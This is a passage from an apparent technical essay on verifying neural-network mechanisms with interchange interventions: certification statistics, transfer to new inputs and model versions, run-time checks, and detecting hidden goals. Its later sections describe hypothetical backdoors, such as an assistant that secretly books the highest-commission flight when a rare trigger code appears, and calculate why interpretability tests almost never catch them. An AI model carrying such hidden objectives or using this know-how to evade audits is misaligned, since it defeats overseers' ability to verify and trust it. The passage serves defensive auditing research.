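At a swap probability of 50 per cent, no reduced network scored close to 0.90. High scores are probably easier to reach at 10 per cent, because most of the state still comes from the base image and the answer will often stay the same. A certificate that included the 0.990 score without the swap probability would be valid but badly misleading.

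The number of tests needed also depends on how far the true score lies above the threshold. A version with 64 merged units had an IIA of 0.929 at the milder setting. Certifying 0.90 by betting took 1,813 tests, and the simpler method had not certified it after 10,000.

The second experiment used the name task in GPT-2 small and a different score. The experimenter runs a corrupted prompt and copies in the states of selected attention heads from the original prompt. Corrupting the prompt lowers the model's preference for the correct name, and the score is the share of that drop that the copying reverses. If the preference is 3 on the original prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.8 after the copying, the recovery is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Asiaee counts anything above 1 as 1, so a circuit that overshoots the original preference still gets full marks.

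Five circuits with 3 to 13 heads had average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. The betting method certified a recovery of 0.90 for each of them after 102 to 118 tests. The simpler method took 1,875 to 1,973 tests for the three largest circuits and did not certify the other two within its limit of 2,000. Certifying 0.95 by betting took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 1,545 for the 7-head circuit, whose average recovery was closest to 0.95.

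The weighted search for failures did less well. To show that an IIA of about 0.55 was below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests, while a weighted search that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To certify 0.90 for a network with a true score of about 0.92, ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and the weighted search needed 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs. The first task was also a poor test of weighted search, because failures that occur in almost half of all swaps are easy to find without it. Weighted sampling should be most useful for rare failures, which these two comparisons did not include.

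Asiaee also checked that the intervals remain valid when a tester looks at the results repeatedly. In 500 runs where a simulated tester looked after every ten tests, the 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time.

### Choosing the best of many maps

All these calculations assume that the tester chose the alignment map before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer tries 100 useless maps, each with a true IIA of 50 per cent, and runs a separate set of 100 tests on each. The best map will typically score 62 or 63 per cent. If each map's 95 per cent interval has exactly a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one interval misses it.

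*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain appeared to respond because standard methods of the time tested many locations without correcting for their number. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for suitable corrections when researchers test circuits by screening thousands of neurons.

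The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 100 maps, each interval may have only a 0.05 per cent chance of error, so that all 100 hold together with 95 per cent confidence. A one-point margin then takes 41,471 tests per map instead of 18,445, and the limit after n tests without a failure rises from about 3/n to 7.6/n. The number of tests per map grows slowly as maps are added, reaching about 53,000 for 1,000 maps.

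DAS adjusts its directions continuously, so there is no finite number of candidates to divide by. Developers can avoid the problem by training the maps and choosing a winner on one set of inputs, then testing only the winner on fresh inputs. That final test needs no correction. But if they dislike the result and choose another map, the same inputs are no longer fresh for testing it. A reviewer could prevent this by withholding the final test set and running the test only once.

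Neither method helps when several incompatible explanations really do score highly. For the network that adds three numbers in one step, more tests would only make the reviewer more certain that two contradictory algorithms both score 100 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a separate problem from estimation error, and argues that in such cases developers should report every explanation that fits.

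Asiaee makes the same distinction. Certified Interventional Fidelity certifies an estimate for a given score and given distributions, but it does not establish that the score captures the mechanism of interest or that the chosen explanation is the true one. In the name task, for example, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all received a certificate for 0.90.

### Average error and worst-case error

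Even an exactly known IIA gives little information about the worst case. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines several measures of how far a high-level model departs from the system it describes. They differ in where they take an average and where they take the maximum. The table shows three of them, and the plain average, for the first AND network, with a wrong answer after a swap counted as an error of 1.

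| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Average over all swaps, as in IIA | 18.75% |
| Average over base inputs and over sources that give the same value, for the worst value | 37.5% |
| Average over base inputs, for the worst copied state | 50% |
| Maximum over all base inputs and copied states | 100% |

In this network the worst value is True. Two source inputs, (True, True) and (True, False), set the first variable to True, and they leave slightly different states in the hidden unit. Pairing them with the four base inputs gives eight swaps, of which three (37.5 per cent) fail. The state from (True, False) alone fails on two of the four base inputs. Only the maximum supports a claim about every swap.

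Beckers and colleagues also define a measure that counts only serious errors. An average error of $10 per payment could mean that every payment is wrong by $10, or that one payment in 10,000 is wrong by $100,000. A bank would want to distinguish these cases, and can do so by measuring how often the error exceeds a stated amount.

The maximum is sometimes the wrong measure because, as Beckers and colleagues point out, the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases. When we set a room to 70°F, we ignore the possibility that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest. This is reasonable because nobody is trying to bring that state about. But fraudsters search a payment system for the rare request that works and then send it repeatedly, so the request's share of the tested inputs does not predict how often they will use it.

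Random testing cannot put a useful limit on the maximum error unless it covers every case. If one swap in a million fails, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. Dividing requests into types and reporting the worst average among them partly solves this problem. The error measure in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) has a similar structure, combining results across a limited range of plausible environments separately from results across interventions. With 20 types of request, showing that each has a failure rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in all 20 limits together, takes about 600 tests per type without a failure, or 12,000 in total. A fraudster could still exploit a rare failure within one type.

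A claim about every case can need far fewer tests if the tester makes the strong assumption that a stated class of descriptions includes the true description of the network. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, the tester starts with all the descriptions in the class that fit the network's ordinary behaviour. The tester then runs an intervention for which these candidates give different predictions, discards those that predicted the wrong result, and repeats. If the assumption holds, then once no permitted intervention can separate the remaining candidates, they all predict the network's response to every permitted intervention correctly, within a small tolerance.

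On networks that read coloured digits, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image for edits up to a fixed size. The certificates held in all 1,728 runs in which the candidate descriptions included the true one. The researchers then built networks that bypass a unit which every candidate treats as important. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, 97 per cent of the runs at the larger of two size limits ended with a false certificate. The procedure missed the bypass because it tests only where candidates disagree, and they all agreed about that unit.

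The procedure does not reveal this error, so the researchers added random tests afterwards. Twenty of them exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. The calculation behind 3/n also gives the number of tests needed. A 95 per cent chance of exposing a false description requires about 60 random tests if it is wrong on 5 per cent of the permitted interventions, and about 30,000 if it is wrong on 0.01 per cent.

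## Does a mechanism verified on tested inputs persist on new ones?

A certificate for IIA covers only the inputs and interventions that the tester declared. A bank that installs the payment system will also receive requests in other wordings and languages, and its supplier will update the model. The argument for relying on interchange tests under these new conditions is inductive.

### The inductive argument

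Suppose a network has added 1,000 pairs of numbers correctly. It may follow a general rule, or it may have memorised the answers. Suppose interchange tests then show where the network stores the first number, and copying that state from one run into another changes the total by the correct amount. A network that had memorised whole answers would probably fail this test, because it would have no separate place for the first number. Passing therefore makes it more likely that the network follows a general rule, which would also work on untested numbers.

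In an invented example, a reviewer estimates, before the interchange tests, a 50 per cent chance that the network follows the rule everywhere, a 45 per cent chance that it has memorised answers, and a 5 per cent chance that it follows the rule except when a trigger appears. The tests contain no trigger, so a network of the first or third kind is certain to pass, while a memorising network passes one time in ten. After a pass, the three probabilities are 84, 8 and 8 per cent. The chance of failure on some new input has fallen from 50 to 16 per cent, which is a real improvement on behavioural evidence alone. But the chance of a trigger has risen from 5 to 8 per cent, because passing is evidence against memorisation but not against a trigger.

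The argument assumes that the network uses the same mechanism on new inputs. Swaps between tested inputs can't establish this, but experiments can measure how often it holds under ordinary changes, such as new wording.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

The most direct evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts helps to predict which answers will be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they used five tasks:

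- choosing the name that occurs only once in a sentence, as in the IOI task
- checking whether a price lies within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- obeying an instruction to act as if it knew nothing about the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from

For each task, they made two changes to the prompts that should not affect how to solve it, such as adding typing errors or replacing dollars with another currency. This gave ten shifted settings.

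Their main method is counterfactual simulation. In the city task, the high-level model has one internal variable, the country, between the city and the answer. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. These form the verified set.
2. Train DAS on pairs from the verified set to find where the model stores the country.
3. Run the new prompt, and record both the model's answer and the state at that location.
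4. Copy the state into runs on several prompts from the verified set.
5. Score the new answer by how often those runs produce the same answer.

Suppose the new prompt asks about Kyoto, after two example cities that are both in Suriname. If the model answers "Japan", and copying its state into prompts about Paris and Lima also gives "Japan", the score is high. If the model answers "Suriname" because of the examples, but the copied state still gives "Japan", the score is low, which suggests that something other than the usual mechanism determined the answer. However, a model that has learned the wrong country for a city will repeat the mistake in every run and get a high score, because the method detects breakdowns in the mechanism, and the mechanism can work perfectly even when the model's knowledge is false.

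The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. After DAS has located the variable, value probing trains a linear classifier on the verified set to distinguish the variable's possible values at that location. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A state that falls between two values, or far from all of them, should get a low score. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which is useful when failures are rare.

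Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline. One was the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to distinguish the internal states behind right and wrong answers, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. They measured performance by AUC-ROC (called AUROC in the simulated-systems study), which here is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

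The table covers six of the ten settings. The confidence column uses the best of four ways to calculate the model's confidence. The probe reads the state at the end of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Task accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the name task | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
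| City task in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Misleading extra option in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier baselines. The probe, which uses no causal information, scored 0.955 on familiar price questions, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but fell to 0.627 after the currency changed. Many features correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, and Huang and colleagues found that the few that still predict correctness on other prompts are mostly those that affect the answer.

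The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores also grew with the size of the shift. In another version of the city task, the two example cities came from one of seven countries. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both reached about 0.93. With Surinamese examples, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

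The results are weakest on the Harry Potter task, which is the closest of the five to a safety rule because success means obeying an instruction to withhold something. Confidence did better than counterfactual simulation on longer passages, and the two were within the margin of error on reworded questions. Researchers know only part of the mechanism behind this task, whereas they know the price and name mechanisms well.

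### Flagging failures and preventing them

The accuracy results from the same experiment are less encouraging. Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less accurate in all ten settings, by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Its accuracy fell most in the name task, from 98 to 71 per cent, when the prompt told a short story and asked which character was likely to receive the object. Although the rule "choose the name that occurs once" still gives the right answer to that question, and the model had a mechanism for applying the rule, it answered more than a quarter of the reworded prompts wrongly.

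Huang and colleagues selected changes that lowered accuracy, so these falls can't be used to estimate how often mechanisms fail in ordinary use. They do refute the strong form of the premise, because rewording a question can be enough to stop a well-studied mechanism from producing the right answer. For the Harry Potter instruction, rewording raised the failure rate from 3 to 8 per cent.

A higher IIA doesn't reliably help either. Candidate locations with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but this relation disappeared near an IIA of 1. Some locations in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A high IIA at one step is little evidence about later steps. In the payment system, for instance, a location that stores the customer's account number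 could pass every swap even if errors arise later, when the system looks up what that customer has authorised.

### Which evidence supports a general claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their type of evidence can support. They sort claims into three levels, following Judea Pearl: what goes together with what, what happens on average after an intervention, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

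| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer's state | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only refusal mechanism, and whether it works against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
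| For one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on any other input |

IIA belongs in the second row because it measures an average effect over a set of prompts. Third-row questions are easier to answer for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one state changed. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when such a rerun answers a third-row question. Even if it always did, the result would apply to only one prompt, and a reviewer worried about deployment needs to know about the others.

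Two case studies from Joshi and colleagues bear on whether a mechanism persists on new inputs. In the first, researchers copy the state of a component, see the behaviour change, and call the component "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but another pathway may also be sufficient, and the model might use that one on a new input. Researchers can partly address this by disabling the component and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In the second, researchers add a direction to the model's internal state, and the model becomes more polite or refuses more often. This shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that the model has a variable for politeness or refusal. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on other distributions, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and combines correctly with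 the rest of the computation.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, and a common pattern was generalising from a single distribution of inputs. The count depends on how a reader interprets verbs such as "encodes". They attribute the gaps more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues take an alternative view, that researchers should worry less about what a method has identified and judge it by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the stand-in and fail on the real task. Their reply seems right, and it applies equally to IIA on a test set.

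Causal theory has a name for the question of when an effect measured in one setting holds in another: transportability. A simple case shows what it requires. Suppose the payment system's IIA is 99 per cent on domestic requests and 80 per cent on foreign ones. If 5 per cent of test requests are foreign, the overall IIA is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 98.05 per cent.

If 40 per cent of requests in deployment are foreign, the predicted IIA is

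0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 91.4 per cent.

The second figure is correct only if domestic requests behave the same way in deployment as in the test, and foreign requests do too. This is still the inductive premise, but a developer can now check it one category at a time. The calculation has no figure for a category absent from the test, such as requests from another AI system. Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability research has largely not yet adopted the tools of transportability, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance.

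### New wording and new languages

Several studies from 2026 have measured transfer directly, mostly for circuits, the components and connections behind a behaviour. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component disabled.

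| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the objects. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Li and colleagues similarly found, using interchange tests on Gemma, that a description that worked for statements near the ends of a list failed for those in the middle.

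A circuit that works on a mixed test set may also contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixture circuit therefore scored well on both because it combined parts of the two separate circuits. A developer whose test set mixes several kinds of request could likewise get a high score without learning that the system handles them differently.

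Circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that circuits change when researchers merely resample the dataset, and that this instability is worse in larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only for one frequency band also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words also worked. The same methods did detect separate mechanisms in a simple case, small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

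These results are more compatible than the two titles suggest. The copying task closely resembles Rai and colleagues' repeated sequences, for which circuits transferred in all nine pairs. Copying seems to rely on much the same computation whatever the material, while finding an object in a list does not. Whether a mechanism persists therefore depends on the task and on how the inputs change, and has to be tested for each combination.

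A circuit found on one prompt can fail badly on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs (2026)* describes two sentences on which GPT-2 must choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits for the two sentences share only 13 per cent of their combined connections. When the researchers applied the first sentence's circuit to the second, a preference of 0.12 for one form of the verb became a preference of 0.22 for the other. This single example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

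The broadest test of alignment maps is across languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find single directions that control grammatical choices, such as "is" after "the man near the cabinet" and "are" after "the men near the cabinet". They trained each direction in one language and tested it in others, using 15 languages, four models and three grammatical constructions. The directions worked significantly better across languages than on control tasks with unrelated words or other constructions. The effect was weaker between languages that differed more in syntax, at all nine sentence positions they analysed.

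A map trained on English payment requests is therefore more likely to work in Dutch than in Japanese. It is harder to say how well it would work, because Boguraev and colleagues measured changes in the odds of the two answers, and a swap can shift those odds considerably without changing which answer the model gives.

A map can fail to transfer even if the algorithm has not changed. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks (2026)* found inconsistent transfer between subject areas and suggests that the model may keep the same structure in different subspaces. To test this, the researchers fitted a transformation from one subspace to the other on 70 per cent of the data and evaluated it on the rest. A developer whose map fails in a new language could retrain it on that language. If the retrained map does well on new inputs, the model may be using the same algorithm in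 a different location. But the certificate applied to the original map, so the developer would have to test the new one from the beginning.

### Fine-tuning and new model versions

Deployed models also change, and there is less evidence about whether their mechanisms persist when they do. The mildest change is further training on similar data. *Spectral Probe-Circuits (2026)* studied a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. Five attention heads that help the model continue repeated sequences kept their role for the next 8,000 training steps. A switch to computer code or other languages might have had a different effect, according to the paper.

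Training a new model from scratch is the other extreme. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. Attention heads in the middle layers were the least consistent between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. A claim about a particular attention head is therefore unlikely to carry over to a retrained model and would need to be tested again.

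Fine-tuning lies between these cases. *Alignment is Localized (2025)* copied middle-layer states from Llama 3.2 Instruct, which Meta had trained on human preferences, into its base model. The base model then behaved more like the Instruct model, so its later layers must be able to use the fine-tuned model's states. This is encouraging for reusing a map after fine-tuning, but the experiment covered only one model family and part of one dataset.

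Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gives a reason for caution. He studied how Olmo-3-7B, an open model, does addition, using published checkpoints from successive stages of fine-tuning. The variable was the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when digits add up to ten or more. Probes could read the carry about equally well in an early version and in the final one. He also trained a separate DAS map for each version and swapped the carry between problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, the early version gave the predicted answer for one pair (1.6 per cent) and the final version for eight (12.5 per cent).

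The swaps did not establish in either version that the model uses the carry as the algorithm does. Dalton leaves open whether he looked in the wrong place, trained the maps poorly, or assumed an algorithm that the model doesn't follow. A developer who monitored only the probe would have concluded that the mechanism had survived the update.

None of these four studies takes an alignment map from one version of a model and measures its IIA on the next, which a developer would need to do after an update. The developer could run the old map on the new version without retraining it, train a fresh map, and compare the two on the same held-out pairs. If the old map still scores well, the earlier evidence still applies to those inputs. If only the fresh map scores well, the variable has probably moved. If neither does, the description may no longer apply, and the developer should treat the updated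 model as untested.

### Checking each request as it arrives

Since a mechanism can fail on new inputs, a developer could check it on every request and send doubtful ones to a person. Counterfactual simulation can do this even when the right answer is unknown, but it requires many extra runs of the network. For an answer of N tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) and K verified prompts, the check needs about N × K runs, compared with N to produce the answer. In the price task, Huang and colleagues read the first 98 tokens of the model's reply. With ten verified prompts, that would mean 980 extra runs. They did not apply the method to a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

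For a payment system that answers only "approve" or "refuse", N is 1 and ten extra runs may be practical. Value probing needs even less compute, about half of what it takes to produce the answer, but it is much less reliable than counterfactual simulation. With Chinese names in the name task, it scored 0.611, compared with 0.997 for counterfactual simulation.

False alarms are the other problem. Huang and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while in deployment most answers should be right. Suppose a check flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. On a balanced test set, 80 per cent of its warnings are justified. If the system is right 96 per cent of the time, among 1,000 answers the check flags 32 of the 40 wrong ones and 192 of the 960 right ones. Only one warning in seven is then justified, and the check misses eight wrong answers.

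A run-time check has an advantage over any test before deployment because any trigger is present in the request it examines. Suppose the secret phrase activates a branch that approves a payment while the "authorised" variable still holds "no". The system answers "approve", but copying the variable into verified requests produces refusals, so the check flags the payment. The check works here only because the branch bypasses the variable. If the branch changes the variable to "yes", the verified requests will also end in approval and the check will let the payment through. It will also let through the thief with the stolen device, because the supposed authorisation variable tracks the device. The ten settings of Huang and colleagues include no planted trigger, so we don't yet know how often the check would catch one.

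## Could interchange tests reveal hidden goal-directed computation?

Hidden goal-directed computation selects outputs for their expected effect on an objective, so it could produce harmful outputs in situations that no fixed rule covers. A branch that approves every payment containing a secret phrase is also dangerous, but it only follows a fixed rule. To look for goal-directed computation with interchange tests, researchers first have to describe it as a causal model.

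### A goal as a causal model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) quotes a formal definition from earlier work. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it maximises that function. Random choices are the least goal-directed, and uniquely optimal choices are the most. Because this definition covers only behaviour, a table that lists the best action for every situation fits it as well as a system that works out the consequences of each action before choosing.

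A hypothesis about the internal computation needs at least three kinds of variable:

- the objective g, which gives each outcome o a score u(o; g)
- the believed situation s, which determines the probability P(o | a, s) of each outcome after an action a
- the value of each action, Q(a) = Σ P(o | a, s) × u(o; g), where the sum runs over all outcomes

The output is the action with the highest value.

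For example, an AI assistant might book one of four flights, labelled A to D. In the base run, the user wants the cheapest flight. A is the cheapest and B is the fastest. In the source run, a different user wants the fastest flight from a different list, in which C is the fastest and D is the cheapest. An experimenter then copies part of the network's state from the source run into the base run.

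| What the copied state holds | Flight booked | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the choice | A | Cheapest in the base run |
| The objective | B | Fastest in the base run |
| The finished choice | C | Chosen in the source run |
| The believed situation | D | Cheapest in the source run |

If the assistant books B on many such pairs, that is good evidence for a separate objective variable, because B is not the answer in either ordinary run. The experimenter can also test the action values by copying only the value of flight D into the base run. If that value is higher than the base run's values for A, B and C, the assistant should book D.

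Two studies of language model agents give a reason to keep these variables separate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats goal-directedness as the combined result of beliefs, planning and action selection. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in a simple grid world, an agent's internal state could contain the information needed for a good move even when the agent made a bad one. Finding the right belief with a probe therefore doesn't establish how the agent uses it.

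### Confirming one goal and ruling out others

The booking test works because different users give the assistant different objectives, but a hidden objective may be the same in every run. Suppose the assistant always gives some weight to the commission its supplier earns on each flight. An interchange intervention can only copy a value that some input produces. Here every input produces the same value for the objective, so copying it has no effect. Testers can still swap the commission figures. If the assistant's choice changes with them, commission matters, but the assistant could be either working out the supplier's income or applying a fixed rule such as "break ties by commission". To swap the objective itself, testers would need a second network without it, perhaps an earlier version of the same model, and the two networks would have to store their variables in compatible ways.

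Confirming a stated goal also takes much less work than ruling out an unstated one. A tester needs one high-level model, one alignment map and a high score on informative pairs to confirm that the assistant pursues the user's objective. Showing that it pursues nothing else would require a negative result for every other objective, at every location in the network, in every form the network could store that objective, and on every input.

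A single negative result rules out very little. If DAS finds no variable for commission, the network might store it in a non-linear form or in a layer that the tester skipped. DAS also needs a hypothesis in advance, and Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that its score does not show how a wrong hypothesis is wrong. A successful test for the user's objective isn't evidence against a second objective either. An assistant that books the cheapest flight and uses commission only to break ties would pass every test in which no two fares are equal.

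### A trigger in one request per million

A toy version of the assistant shows what happens when the second objective is usually inactive. The intended rule is to book the cheapest flight. The network has three internal parts:

- Z holds the letter of the cheapest flight.
- W holds the letter of the flight with the highest commission.
- T is 1 if the request contains a certain booking code, the trigger, and 0 otherwise.

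The assistant books the flight in Z when T is 0 and the flight in W when T is 1. The tester's high-level model has one variable, the cheapest flight, which the alignment map pairs with Z. T and W have no counterpart in that model. Each test copies Z from a source run into a base run, and the high-level model predicts that the assistant will book the flight whose letter was copied.

Suppose the trigger appears in one request per million, and the tester runs 10,000 tests with a new base and a new source each time. The chance that at least one of the 20,000 requests contains the trigger is

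1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2 per cent.

A test that includes the trigger may still pass. If the trigger is in the source request, the swap copies Z, which is correct, and leaves T at 0, so the network passes. Only a trigger in the base request can cause a failure, and the chance of meeting one there is half as large, at 1 per cent. Even then, if the letters are random, the flight with the highest commission has the predicted letter one time in four, and the network still passes. The chance of at least one failed test is therefore about 0.75 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take about four million tests.

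If one test does fail, the IIA is still 99.99 per cent. With a less accurate map, where 3 per cent of ordinary swaps fail, that failure would be one among about 300 and even harder to notice. A tester who read the failures one by one might notice that the assistant had booked the flight with the highest commission, but the average would not show this. In a service with ten million requests a day, the trigger would appear about ten times a day, and anyone who knew the code could use it deliberately.

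### Intervening outside the map

The hidden branch lies outside the alignment map, so one could test for it by swapping the parts that the map leaves out. In the toy network, the test would copy T and W from the source run and leave Z alone. Under the intended algorithm, the output should not change. But if the source request contains the trigger, the swap sets T to 1, and the assistant books the source's highest-commission letter. This test detects triggers in the source request but misses those in the base request, because the swap overwrites the base run's value of T.

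The table compares the options for 10,000 pairs of requests.

| Check | Where the trigger must be | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swap Z | Base request | 0.75% |
| Swap T and W | Source request | 0.75% |
| Do both swaps on each pair | Either request | 1.5% |
| Read the unmodified answers to all 20,000 requests | Either request | 1.5% |
| Set T to 1 directly | Neither | Almost 100% |

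Swapping the remainder, as causal scrubbing does systematically, helps detect a side route that ordinary requests activate. If only a rare trigger activates the side route, doing both swaps works no better than reading the assistant's answers.

Setting T directly is the only check that needs no triggered request. In this network it exposes the branch almost at once, but the tester has to know which unit to set. A model the size of Alpaca has 4,096 dimensions in each of 32 layers, or 131,072 coordinates at every word position. A tester could push each coordinate to a high value in turn, but if the branch runs only when two are high together, there are about 8.6 billion pairs to try. The network might also compare commissions only when the trigger is present. W would then be empty on ordinary requests, and setting T to 1 would not reveal what the branch does.

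False alarms are likely too. Grant and colleagues showed that unnatural states can activate pathways that no input uses, so a harmless network would also change its answer under many of these pushes. To find out whether an alarm matters, the tester has to find a request that produces the state. Such a request would settle the question, because anyone could run it and see which flight the assistant books.

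### Redundant causes

Even with a triggered request available, swapping one part at a time can miss the cause. Mueller traces this problem to the idea behind most interventions on neural networks, that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In his example, taken from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. Because the bottle would still break if only one of them threw, the rule implies that neither rock caused the damage.

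Suppose the assistant has two trigger detectors, T1 and T2, and books the highest-commission flight if either is on. A tester takes a request that turns on both detectors and replaces T1's value with its value from an ordinary request. The assistant still books the same flight, and it does so again if the tester replaces only T2. Each detector looks irrelevant when tested alone, but replacing both would make the assistant book the cheapest flight, as it does for ordinary requests.

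In a related case, one cause pre-empts another. If Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, Billy's doesn't break it, but would have if hers had missed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small work this way. A developer who removes one hidden branch could therefore leave a second one that takes over. Mueller considers pre-emption the easier problem because researchers can disable the components they have found and then check whether others start to matter.

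Testing every combination would solve both problems, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a more practical approach, in which researchers remove a component's activity when it is active and inject high activity when it is inactive. The two detectors show why both interventions are necessary.

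| When the hidden branch operates | Turn off one detector on a triggered request | Turn on one detector on an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| If either detector is on | No change | Branch starts |
| Only if both detectors are on | Branch stops | No change |

A tester needs a triggered request to turn a detector off, but not to turn one on. If the branch runs only when both detectors are on, a tester without the trigger would therefore miss it by changing only one detector.

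Effects can also cancel before they reach the output. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a preference for commission could raise the value of an expensive flight, and a later check could lower it again. IIA compares only the outputs, so it would show no effect. If the check failed on some request, the preference could decide the booking.

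It is unclear how common the first kind of redundancy is. Mueller notes that nobody had documented simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. Several components usually contribute to an effect, so each makes a measurable difference. This is less reassuring for IIA than for graded measures, because a component that provides a third of the effect may never change the answer on its own.

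### Learned planning in Sokoban

Researchers have used causal tests on networks that play Sokoban to study goal-directed computation that nobody programmed. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what each move does.

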